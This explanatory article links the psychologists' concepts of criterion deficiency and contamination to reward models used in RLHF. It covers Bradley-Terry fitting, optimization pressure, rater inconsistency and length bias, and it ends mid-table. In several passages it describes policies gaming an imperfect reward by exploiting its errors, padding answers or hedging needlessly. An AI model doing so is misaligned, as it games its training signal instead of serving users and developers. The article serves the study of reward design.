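# Criterion deficiency and contamination in reward models

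## What are criterion deficiency and contamination, and what is a reward model?

Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination are terms from industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, for two flaws in a measure of job performance. A measure is deficient if it leaves out something that matters to the job, and contaminated if it is affected by something that has no part in the job. A reward model is a machine learning program, trained on people's judgements, that scores the responses of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). Developers use the scores to train the language model further. The quality of work and the quality of answers cannot be measured directly, so psychologists and developers both act on a number that stands in for what they care about.

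### Why employers need a criterion

Psychologists call that number the criterion. To find out whether people who score high on an aptitude test go on to do good work, an employer has to score the work too. The usual study correlates the two sets of scores. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) gives an invented example of 400 people. Of the 100 with high test scores, 98 later did adequate work or better; of the 100 with low scores, 53 did. The correlation is 0.40, which is ordinary for such studies. The employer can rely on this result only if whoever sorted the work into "unacceptable" and "adequate" did so correctly. Otherwise, the study shows only that test scores predict the ratings, which tells the employer little about whom to hire.

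Employers also base decisions directly on criterion measures. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, lists promotion, pay, training decisions and "redirecting worker behavior" among the uses of these measures.

For decades, however, psychologists put much more work into the tests than into the criteria. Captain John Jenkins, who led the US Navy's aviation psychologists in the Second World War, remarked in 1946 that the literature from 1920 to 1940 had hundreds of articles on building predictors and almost none on what they were supposed to predict. The war had shown why this mattered, as the National Research Council's *Psychological Testing and the Challenge of the Criterion* (1991) recounts at some length.

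Between 1926 and 1935, about 61 percent of American air cadets failed flight training. With war coming, the services needed tens of thousands of pilots, and they brought in psychologists to write selection tests. The criterion was completion of advanced training, and the tests predicted it very well. To check them, the Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training whatever their scores, and a little over 70 percent failed. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands failed, compared with 23.9 percent in the highest.

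Jenkins and his colleagues wanted to know whether the tests picked out good combat pilots or merely good trainees. They went to the Pacific and asked 2,872 experienced combat pilots to name, in writing, two men they would gladly fly with as wingman and two they would not want as their own wingman. The pilots named 4,325 men. None of the tests that predicted success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. The Army Air Force's own combat studies, which used strike photographs and ratings of effectiveness, had similar results.

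That null result may be partly statistical, because everyone in the combat studies had already passed training, and correlations shrink in a group selected that way. A comrade's nomination is also an imperfect measure of skill in the air. Still, the services had validated their tests against completion of training and had no evidence that the tests also predicted performance in combat. Another psychologist, Rains Wallace, complained in 1965 that the profession had kept concentrating "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate."

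### The ultimate criterion

All these measures were standing in for what the psychologist Robert Thorndike, in 1949, named the "ultimate criterion". He defined it as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training" and described it as "very complex and never completely accessible."

Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* uses the example of an administrative assistant. A good one would have typing speed and accuracy, punctuality, initiative, knowledge of procedures, filing skills, spoken and written communication skills, and good relations with clients, coworkers and supervisors. The list is incomplete, and each item must be defined before anyone can score it, so an employer will settle for an "actual criterion" made of the parts that seem important and are easy to observe. In Brown's diagram, the actual criterion covers parts of the job such as typing speed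 and punctuality but misses filing, communication and creativity. It also includes how much the supervisor likes the assistant and how attractive the assistant is, neither of which is part of doing the job well.

Cost explains only part of the gap. Some goals are impossible in principle to measure directly, or nearly so. For example, a peacetime army cannot score its soldiers in combat and has to find a substitute. People also disagree about the goal. Gottfredson suggests asking a group of workers in the same job how to measure good performance, to see how hard it is to get consensus. Finally, psychologists can check a test against the criterion, but there is generally no further standard to check the criterion against, only judgement and theory about what helps the organization. They call these difficulties "the criterion problem".

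### Deficiency and contamination in training grades

After the war the US military continued to judge its aptitude tests by how well they predicted training grades, which were credible, fairly reliable and already on file. The grades came largely from written tests of job knowledge, and the National Research Council used them to illustrate both faults. Such grades are contaminated if the written test depends more on verbal ability than the job does, because recruits who read and write well then get better grades than their work would earn. They are deficient if the test leaves out tasks that involve handling equipment, which can be crucial on the job.

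A more realistic measure can have the same problems. If the examiners watch soldiers perform the tasks, the test may still cover only a small or untypical fraction of the job (deficiency), and the examiners' marks may respond to the soldier's race, gender or appearance (contamination). Numerical measures can have these problems too. Gottfredson reports that critics of sales volume and production records objected that these cover only part of what a worker does and also vary with working conditions the worker does not control.

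Contamination can make a test seem to predict performance better than it does. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the field's professional society, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions. The rating may reflect the score more than the decisions. The test will then seem to predict performance, partly because its score influenced the rating used as the criterion. The psychologists Brogden and Taylor considered contamination most serious when, as in this case, the bias correlates with the predictor.

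Deficiency and contamination can only be judged against a defined goal, and people can reasonably define that goal differently. Failures in training are expensive, so an army might decide that being easy to train is part of what it wants from a recruit. Some of the influence of verbal ability on training grades would then be legitimate, and the same written test, with the same scores, would be less contaminated.

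### Brogden and Taylor's four faults

Deficiency and contamination come from a longer list. Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, complained that psychologists insisted on validating tests but had given little systematic thought to building criteria. They set out four ways in which a criterion can be biased, which SIOP gives in adapted form:

- **Criterion deficiency**: the criterion omits pertinent elements.
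- **Criterion contamination**: the criterion includes extraneous elements.
- **Criterion scale unit bias**: the units of the scale are unequal.
- **Criterion distortion**: the criterion combines its elements with the wrong weights.

Scale unit bias is the least familiar of these. In the example of the 400 workers, the four grades of work (unacceptable, adequate, above average, superior) can be scored 1, 2, 3 and 4. These scores are equally spaced, so averaging them gives each step up the same value. If the step from unacceptable to adequate is actually worth five times the step from above average to superior, an average over many workers will mislead, even though every worker is in the right category.

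Distortion is easiest to see when the weights are written down. The Marine Corps gave its infantry riflemen a hands-on test in which a core of basic duties made up 60 percent of the total, live rifle fire 25 percent and some advanced tasks 15 percent. Within the core, land navigation counted three times as much as hand grenades. These weights may be right, but if they are wrong, the total is a distorted criterion, even though it contains nothing irrelevant and may leave nothing out.

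A little algebra shows how close these faults are to one another. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of features of the work, and the criterion is a weighted sum of the same features with other weights:

$$T = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad C = \sum_i v_i x_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount of feature $i$, $w_i$ is how much it really matters and $v_i$ is how much it moves the score. The criterion is deficient if some feature has $w_i \neq 0$ but $v_i = 0$, and contaminated if some feature has $w_i = 0$ but $v_i \neq 0$. It is distorted if, among features where both weights are nonzero, the ratio $v_i / w_i$ differs from one feature to another. Scale unit bias, where the criterion contains a stretched or squashed version of $x_i$, doesn't show up in the weights. This is only a sketch, because real performance need not be a weighted sum. Under these definitions, a feature with a very small $v_i$ is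 distorted on a strict reading and deficient on a looser one. The National Research Council takes the looser reading and counts a criterion as deficient if it "underrepresents" an important aspect of performance.

### Messick's pair, and the question of random error

Psychologists who study tests in general use a similar pair of terms. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, named two major threats to the meaning of a score. "Construct underrepresentation", which closely matches deficiency, occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. "Construct-irrelevant variance", which closely matches contamination, occurs when an assessment is too broad and scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Messick thought that both threats operate in every assessment.

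He further divided the irrelevant variance by direction. Irrelevant difficulty pushes some people's scores too low, as when a test of subject knowledge demands more reading skill than the subject does. Irrelevant easiness pushes scores too high, as when the wording of a question gives away the answer, or when a student already knows the passage in a reading test. He also warned that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be an irrelevant influence on a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the target on a test of "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers had defined to include communication.

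Authors disagree about whether random error belongs under contamination. Brown divides contamination into random measurement error and systematic bias. Messick's definition suggests that random error does not belong, because he wrote of "excess *reliable* variance", and reliable variance is the part that recurs when the measurement is repeated. Gottfredson also treats contamination and deficiency as sources of bias, separate from unreliability.

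It makes sense to prefer the narrower usage, which keeps "contamination" for influences that persist from one measurement to the next, because random error is a different problem with a different remedy. When a psychologist uses a criterion only to choose between tests, and has data on enough people, random error in the criterion does little harm. As Gottfredson explains, a noisier criterion leads to the same choice of tests, with all their weights shrunk in proportion, so the employer picks the same applicants. A systematic influence, however, can favour the wrong test no matter how much data the psychologist has. Random error does matter when an organization pays or promotes people on their scores, because the organization is then sometimes rewarding luck. The remedy is to measure again and take the average.

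Attaching pay or promotion to a score can also change the score, which Gottfredson calls "susceptibility to compromise". Supervisors may rate candidly for research but adjust their ratings once money depends on them, and workers may behave differently when they know someone is watching. Gottfredson cites Bartlett's 1983 finding that scores on the same performance measure, taken once for research and once for appraisal, were sometimes uncorrelated.

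### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on examples of good responses written by people. This is seldom enough, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), because good examples are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to define through a single correct response. People find it much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this.

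The procedure starts with comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a data set of such judgements, where the prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking a current source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The training data include the prompt and both responses, with the preferred one marked. The rater may have cared about the right name, the full sentence or the word of caution, but the comparison does not record which.

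To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring response $A$ to response $B$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}.$$

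Suppose raters choose $A$ over $B$ in 75 of 100 comparisons. The odds are three to one, which the formula converts to a reward difference of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If raters prefer $B$ to a third response, $C$, by the same margin, the difference between $A$ and $C$ is about 2.2. The formula then predicts that raters would choose $A$ over $C$ 90 times in 100, although nobody has compared the two.

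A reward has meaning only relative to another reward, because rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit the raters' choices exactly as well as rewards of 101.1 and 100. The formula also assumes a single scale, so if raters prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. A 75 percent majority gives the same difference of 1.1 whether every rater was somewhat unsure or three quarters were certain and the rest were certain of the opposite.

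With only three responses one could work out the rewards by hand. A chatbot can produce more responses than anyone could ever compare, so developers train a model to predict the reward of responses that no rater has seen. They typically take a language model that has already learned from text, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. In the simplest form the reward is

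$$r_\eta(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y),$$

where $\phi(x, y)$ is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 for the model Mistral 7B), and $\eta$ is a list of weights of the same length. Training adjusts the parameters so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the raters' actual choices as high a probability as possible. It does this by maximizing the average of $\log P(\text{preferred response wins})$ over all the comparisons.

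Widening the difference in reward improves this objective only up to a point. For $A$ and $B$, equal rewards give an average of $-0.69$, and a difference of 1.1 gives the best possible average, $-0.56$. A difference of 3 lowers it to $-0.80$, because the model then assigns too low a probability to $B$, which a quarter of raters chose. In practice most pairs get only one or a few judgements, so the model has to combine information across prompts through the features in $\phi$. If $\phi$ is fixed, fitting the model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

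### Optimizing against the score

The finished reward model can now score any response, and developers use it to change what the language model produces. In this setting the language model is called the policy, and the base policy is the same model before this step. Simply maximizing the expected reward tends to go badly. The reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far enough from the base may end up exploiting its errors rather than getting any better. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

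$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \tau\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the base policy and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution of responses has moved from another. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the policy puts more weight on responses that the base policy rarely gave. The number $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty for this divergence, so a small $\tau$ means strong optimization pressure.

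The objective has an exact solution, in which each response's probability under the base policy is multiplied by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose a base policy gives only the responses $A$ and $B$, equally often, and their rewards differ by $\ln 3$, as before. At $\tau = 1$ the optimized policy gives $A$ 75 percent of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who preferred it. At $\tau = 0.5$ it gives $A$ 90 percent of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$ the odds in favor of $A$ are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to one, so users will almost never see $B$, even though a quarter of the raters preferred it.

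Nobody can compute this solution for a real language model, because that would require summing over every possible response. Developers instead approximate it with an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones somewhat more likely while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Other methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization, train the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

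Best-of-N needs no further training of the policy. For each prompt, the developer draws $N$ responses from the base policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Increasing $N$ raises both the optimization pressure and the amount of computation. With the base policy above and $N = 4$, the result is $A$ unless all four draws are $B$, so $A$ appears 15 times in 16. Unlike the KL-penalized objective, best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so $A$ would appear just as often if its reward were only slightly higher than $B$'s. The KL divergence from the base policy is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 for $N = 4$ and 1.84 for $N = 16$.

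Rewards can also come from sources other than human raters. Liu and colleagues mention two common extensions of RLHF. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another language model makes the comparisons. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the response by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. For tasks with no such check, developers sometimes write a rubric, a list of things that a good response should do, and have a language model mark the response on each item. The reward is the total of these marks, with weights chosen by the developers. Any of these rewards can replace $r(x, y)$ in the penalized objective or be used to rank the candidates in best-of-N.

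## How do the two terms apply to a reward model?

The algebra used above for job performance carries over to rewards with a change of letters. Let $x_i$ be the features of a response, $U$ the target (what the designers want from the response) and $R$ the reward:

$$U = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad R = \sum_i r_i x_i.$$

The reward $R$ is deficient if it omits a feature that counts in $U$, contaminated if it includes a feature that doesn't count in $U$, and distorted if it gives the features they share the wrong relative weights.

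Machine-learning researchers do not seem to have applied this pair of terms to reward models, but some of their own definitions come close. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that the true reward depends only on "causal" attributes and sets every coefficient on a "spurious" attribute to zero, which is the condition $w_i = 0$. Distortion corresponds to what *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls "misweighting", and to the rewards in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) that get the trade-off between two features wrong. The relative weights can also be unstable. When a language model scores how well a response serves several people at once, rewording the material without changing its meaning changes the score, and *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) traces this to shifts in the weight that each person implicitly gets.

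### A three-feature example

Consider three features of a response: accuracy, candour about uncertainty (whether the response admits what is doubtful) and length. For simplicity, assume they are independent across responses, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The designers value accuracy most, candour somewhat less and length not at all, so their weights are $w = (0.6, 0.4, 0)$. The reward's weights are $r = (0.5, 0, 0.5)$. The reward is deficient because it omits candour, and contaminated because it includes length. It is not distorted, because accuracy is the only feature with a nonzero weight in both $w$ and $r$.

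Suppose one response is one standard deviation above average in accuracy and candour and one below average in length. Its value to the designers is 1.0, but its reward is 0. A second response is one standard deviation above average in length, average in accuracy and one below average in candour. Its value to the designers is −0.4, but its reward is 0.5. Best-of-N would choose the second response because it has the higher reward.

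Over all responses, however, the reward follows the target fairly well. For independent standardized features,

$$\mathrm{corr}(U, R) = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}} = \frac{0.30}{0.721 \times 0.707} \approx 0.59.$$

An employer would be pleased with an aptitude test that correlated this well with job performance. If the features are normally distributed, $U$ and $R$ put a random pair of responses in the same order with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is their correlation. Here that probability is about 70 percent. Developers often judge reward models by a similar figure, the share of test comparisons in which the model ranks the better response higher.

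Neither the correlation nor the ranking accuracy can tell them what is wrong with the reward, because very different rewards have nearly the same figures:

| Fault | Accuracy | Candour | Length | Correlation with $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient and contaminated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Contaminated only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Distorted only | 0.04 | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Deficient only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |

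The reward that is only contaminated includes everything the designers want, in the right proportions, but also gives a lot of weight to length. The reward that is only distorted gives length no weight but counts candour 25 times as heavily as accuracy. Optimizing a policy against each of these four rewards would produce quite different results, since only two of them favour longer responses.

To tell deficiency from contamination, one has to change one thing at a time and see how the score responds. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models acting as judges, which is one way of producing rewards. They made small edits to the material being judged. Some edits changed only the style and should have left the verdict the same, while others changed something relevant and should have shifted it in a direction that human annotators had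 established. The judges scored 0.945 on keeping their verdict when they should, but only 0.319 on changing it when they should. The first test, which looks for contamination, would on its own have made the judges look nearly perfect. Their verdicts tended to change when an edit made a claim broader, but mostly not when it made the claim more certain, which is rather like a reward that gives no weight to candour.

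Agreement with human scores can also hide contamination in a measure. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade how appropriately language learners phrase their requests, shows this with simulated data. Length correlates 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the models' scores. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because polite requests often need extra words. The contamination is the additional effect of length on the models' scores, which rise by 0.23 points more than the human scores for each additional standard deviation of length. This effect was built into the simulation, but none of the tutorial's five earlier steps detected it. The tutorial calls the problem construct-irrelevant variance, which is Messick's term.

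### How an omission becomes a contamination

In the table, the two faults are separate entries in a list of weights, but when developers fit a reward model to data, one fault can cause the other.

Suppose now that accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with length, perhaps because complete answers take more words. Raters judge responses exactly by $U$, so none of them cares about length. The scorer is linear, and its inputs measure candour and length but not accuracy. Write $a$, $c$ and $\ell$ for accuracy, candour and length. Accuracy then has a part that length predicts and a remainder $e$ that is unrelated to either input:

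$$a = 0.3\,\ell + e, \qquad U = 0.6\,a + 0.4\,c = 0.4\,c + 0.18\,\ell + 0.6\,e.$$

The scorer has no information about $e$, so the best linear fit gives candour a weight of 0.4 and length a weight of $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. A reward model usually learns from choices by logistic regression rather than from scores by least squares. With normally distributed features, this difference in training only shrinks both weights by the same factor.

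Collecting more comparisons will not remove the 0.18 weight on length, because it is the correct solution to the fitting problem. On these responses the weight improves the reward, which correlates 0.61 with the target when it includes length and 0.55 when it uses candour alone. The weight can do harm if length stops correlating with accuracy, for instance because a policy has started to pad its answers. If that correlation falls to zero, the reward's correlation with the target falls to 0.51, which is lower than the 0.55 from candour alone.

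This can happen even if the scorer has a partial measure of accuracy. If one of its inputs is an indicator of accuracy with half of its variance noise, length still gets a weight of about 0.09. This case is probably more realistic, since a language model has some information about which statements are true.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same situation with a causal diagram. Some features that determine the true reward are missing from the learner's inputs, while nuisance features, which don't affect the true reward, are present. The learned reward can then do well on test comparisons and still lead to poor behaviour when a policy optimizes it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) draws a similar diagram for language models, with length as the nuisance feature.

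The labels describe the finished reward, not the cause of its faults. The scorer above has only one underlying problem, yet it is both deficient in accuracy and contaminated by length. The labels also depend on which features are listed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are known. Length is spurious if the list includes accuracy, but if the list has only candour and length, length counts as relevant because longer responses have a higher expected true reward. They accept that their definition will sometimes classify length as relevant, and consider this the cautious choice when preference data alone cannot show what causes what.

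They also point out that the weights $r_i$ are the best linear approximation to the reward on a particular set of responses, so a different set will generally give different weights. If developers test a reward model on one collection of responses and then train a policy that produces another, the weights they measured may no longer apply. Lamparth and colleagues prove that when a developer edits a reward to remove one bias, test scores can fail to show whether the edit succeeded, shifted the bias to another feature or made the true outcome worse. All three can produce identical scores on the test responses, including ranking accuracy, even if the tester knows the true reward of every test response. To distinguish them, the tester has to look at what a policy does when it is optimized against the edited reward.

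### What is the fault relative to?

The discussion so far has taken $w$ as given, but a theorem in *CARMO* (2024) shows how much depends on it. For any finite list of criteria, some possible true reward is uncorrelated with every weighted combination of them. The proof constructs this reward specifically to be uncorrelated with the criteria, so it does not show that real rubrics miss everything. It does mean that a list of features can be complete only relative to a particular target.

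Organizations have different targets. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that a general reward model has to score things like whether a response rightly refused a request, and that the right answer depends on the application and the policies that govern it. If one company wants its chatbot to refuse medical questions and another does not, a reward that gives no weight to such refusals is deficient only for the first company.

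Even within one company there are several candidates for $w$. The designers have aims and write guidelines, raters use the guidelines to judge responses, and developers fit a model to the judgements. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a similar sequence for measuring any abstract property of an AI system. Someone has to narrow a broad "background concept" down to an explicit definition, build instruments (including annotation guidelines and trained classifiers) that put the definition into practice, and apply them to produce measurements. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instruments. Labellers then have to supply their own definitions, which may differ.

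Some preference data sets leave out the written definition on purpose. Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers who produced its HH-RLHF data use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their individual opinion rather than an external rubric. Such raters have no written definition to depart from, but their judgements can still differ from what the designers hoped for.

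A single behaviour can be a fault at one link of this chain and accurate measurement at the next. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, gives an example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say, and listed some possible outcomes. The researchers had told their raters to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that the raters therefore tended to favour hedged responses, and that the reward model learned this preference.

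If that is right, the reward model measured the raters' judgements faithfully. The raters, too, were following their instructions, at least as written. But the researchers presumably wanted doubt where there was something to doubt, and the pumpkin's prospects were clear enough. Compared with the researchers' aims, the reward for needless hedging is contamination, and it entered somewhere between the aims and the raters' reading of the guidelines. (A plain weighted sum of hedging and other features cannot express such an aim, because the value of a hedge depends on the question. One would have to add a term for hedging combined with real uncertainty.)

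### Measuring the links

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured two of the links in two sets of comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. Neither set came with a full list of principles, so they took 21 from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and had GPT-4o decide which response each principle favoured. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, the human raters still chose the other response 28.9 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF.

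Those percentages are not error rates, because the raters had not been given these 21 principles and GPT-4o's reading of a principle such as "reject cruelty" is itself a judgement. The HH-RLHF raters were free to follow their own intuition, and a rater who did so may have been measuring a different target quite accurately.

To compare reward models with their raters, Buyl and colleagues worked out which principles usually took priority when principles conflicted. The reward models they trained on the raters' choices ordered most pairs of principles as the raters did but reversed between 14 and 21 percent of them. One model ranked respecting non-Western views much lower than the raters had. These changes in priority are distortion relative to the raters, or something close to it.

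The trained reward models went against the agreed principles less often than the raters did, about 22 or 23 percent of the time in HH-RLHF. This would make sense if some of the raters' departures were random, because fitting a model averages over many judgements. A reward model can therefore be closer to a given target than the raters it learned from.

This complicates the proposal in *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) that losses of validity multiply along a chain. If three stages lose 30, 20 and 25 percent of the valid signal, 42 percent is left. Caban offers the formula as a heuristic for tests of AI agents, and it will underestimate the remaining signal wherever a later stage corrects an earlier one. Caban's point about agreement among raters applies more directly to reward models. If several raters agree about a distorted input, their agreement shows only that they all saw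 the same distortion.

### Do raters' judgements express preferences?

RLHF assumes that the rater has a preference and that the task captures it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these assumptions are often wrong. They draw on sixty years of behavioural research, beginning with Converse's 1964 finding that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later studies found that people form many preferences on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind.

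Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference and answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference comes from real considerations but depends on which of them happen to be salient. A measurement artifact results from a failure of the task, such as careless reading. A genuine preference should be stable over time and across wordings.

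They then looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, the data set with the question about South Africa's president, they found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points between two wordings of essentially the same prompt. One rater scored a request for help in overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

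Less consistent raters also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than more consistent ones. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Several limitations weaken these results. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the breakdown does not show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The test of wording used only seven pairs of prompts. Both analyses rely on numerical ratings, but reward models usually learn from comparisons. Changes in how someone uses the scale tend to cancel out in comparisons. A rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain some of the link between consistency and high harm ratings.

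Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the raters' inconsistencies, because these persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would produce better reward models.

The kind of inconsistency in raters' judgments matters more for deficiency and contamination than the amount. A non-attitude is mostly random error, which tends to average out and which the narrower usage does not count as contamination. But raters can share a reaction to a text's wording rather than its meaning, and if a reward model learns that reaction, it is contamination.

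Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss a problem that no consistency test can detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, and each may apply their reading with perfect consistency. The reward model then learns a blend of the three, which may not be what any rater or designer had in mind.

### When people dispute the target

A more basic objection is that the definitions of deficiency and contamination both depend on $w$, and people may disagree about it. If some people value long answers and others do not, there seems to be no fact about whether length has $w = 0$, and anyone who calls a reward contaminated is just siding with the second group. The dispute is real. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing the influence of length, acknowledges that human preferences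 may not be entirely independent of it. Thorough explanations are longer, and users sometimes ask for detail.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) address a similar difficulty by borrowing the idea of a measurement model from the social sciences. Such a model links an unobservable construct, such as socioeconomic status, to observable properties, such as income. The link is an assumption, and testing it requires defining the construct. One of their tests is whether a measure draws on "those—and only those" properties related to the construct. A deficient measure fails this test because it omits some related properties, and a contaminated one fails because it includes unrelated ones.

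Their examples include software that American healthcare providers use to choose patients for extra care. The developers said the target was to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted future costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as on need, and Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with similar needs. Only 18 percent of the patients one model selected were Black. Because the target was explicit, the measure's faults are easy to identify. Costs did not reflect untreated needs (deficiency), and they rose with better access even when needs were no greater (contamination).

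Some traditions hold that when people dispute a construct, they must settle on a single understanding of it before anyone can validate a measure. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical. They ask only that whoever builds a measure state which understanding it is meant to capture. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its developer answered that a high-risk score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because each side had its own idea of what fairness required. Jacobs and Wallach think the argument about formulas obscured this disagreement about values.

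The same reply works for the three-feature example. Suppose a second team of designers does value detail and has $w = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. Judged by that target, the reward with $r = (0.5, 0, 0.5)$ is distorted rather than contaminated by length, because it gives length too much weight relative to accuracy. Its correlation with the target is 0.85, compared with 0.59 for the first team's target. It is still deficient, because it gives no weight to candour, which both teams want. Once a team has stated its target, each label has a definite meaning, and some labels will be the same for everyone in the dispute.

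The designers' aims are the most useful standard for judging a reward model. If the raters' judgements were the standard, any taste the raters shared would be part of the target, and we could not fault a reward for favouring, say, flattery that they enjoy. If the written guidelines were the standard, we could not say that the guidelines themselves were bad. But nobody can inspect the designers' aims directly, so a label sometimes rests on a guess about what they wanted, as it does with the pumpkin. Designers can also want the wrong things. The InstructGPT paper mentions that a customer might want a model that maximizes the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want. A reward that captured this aim perfectly would be neither deficient nor contaminated.

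## Is length bias a case of contamination?

Length is the usual example of an irrelevant feature that reward models favour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) lists wordiness and formatting among the traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. If that is right, any weight a reward model gives to length is contamination. There is good evidence that reward models have favoured long answers, but it is harder to establish whether those answers deserved their higher scores, because a longer answer often contains more information.

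### How much of the gain was length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small language models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical forum (Stack) and comparisons generated by a language model (RLCD). Training raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

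To see how much of the higher reward came from the extra length, they grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. Within bins, 2 percent of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. Few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so they repeated the comparison with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together. The shares were then 15, 19 and 57 percent, respectively.

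They also discarded the learned reward and rewarded length alone, using a score that peaked at a target length and fell away on either side. Language models acted as judges and compared the results with answers from before training. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won, with the average length in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
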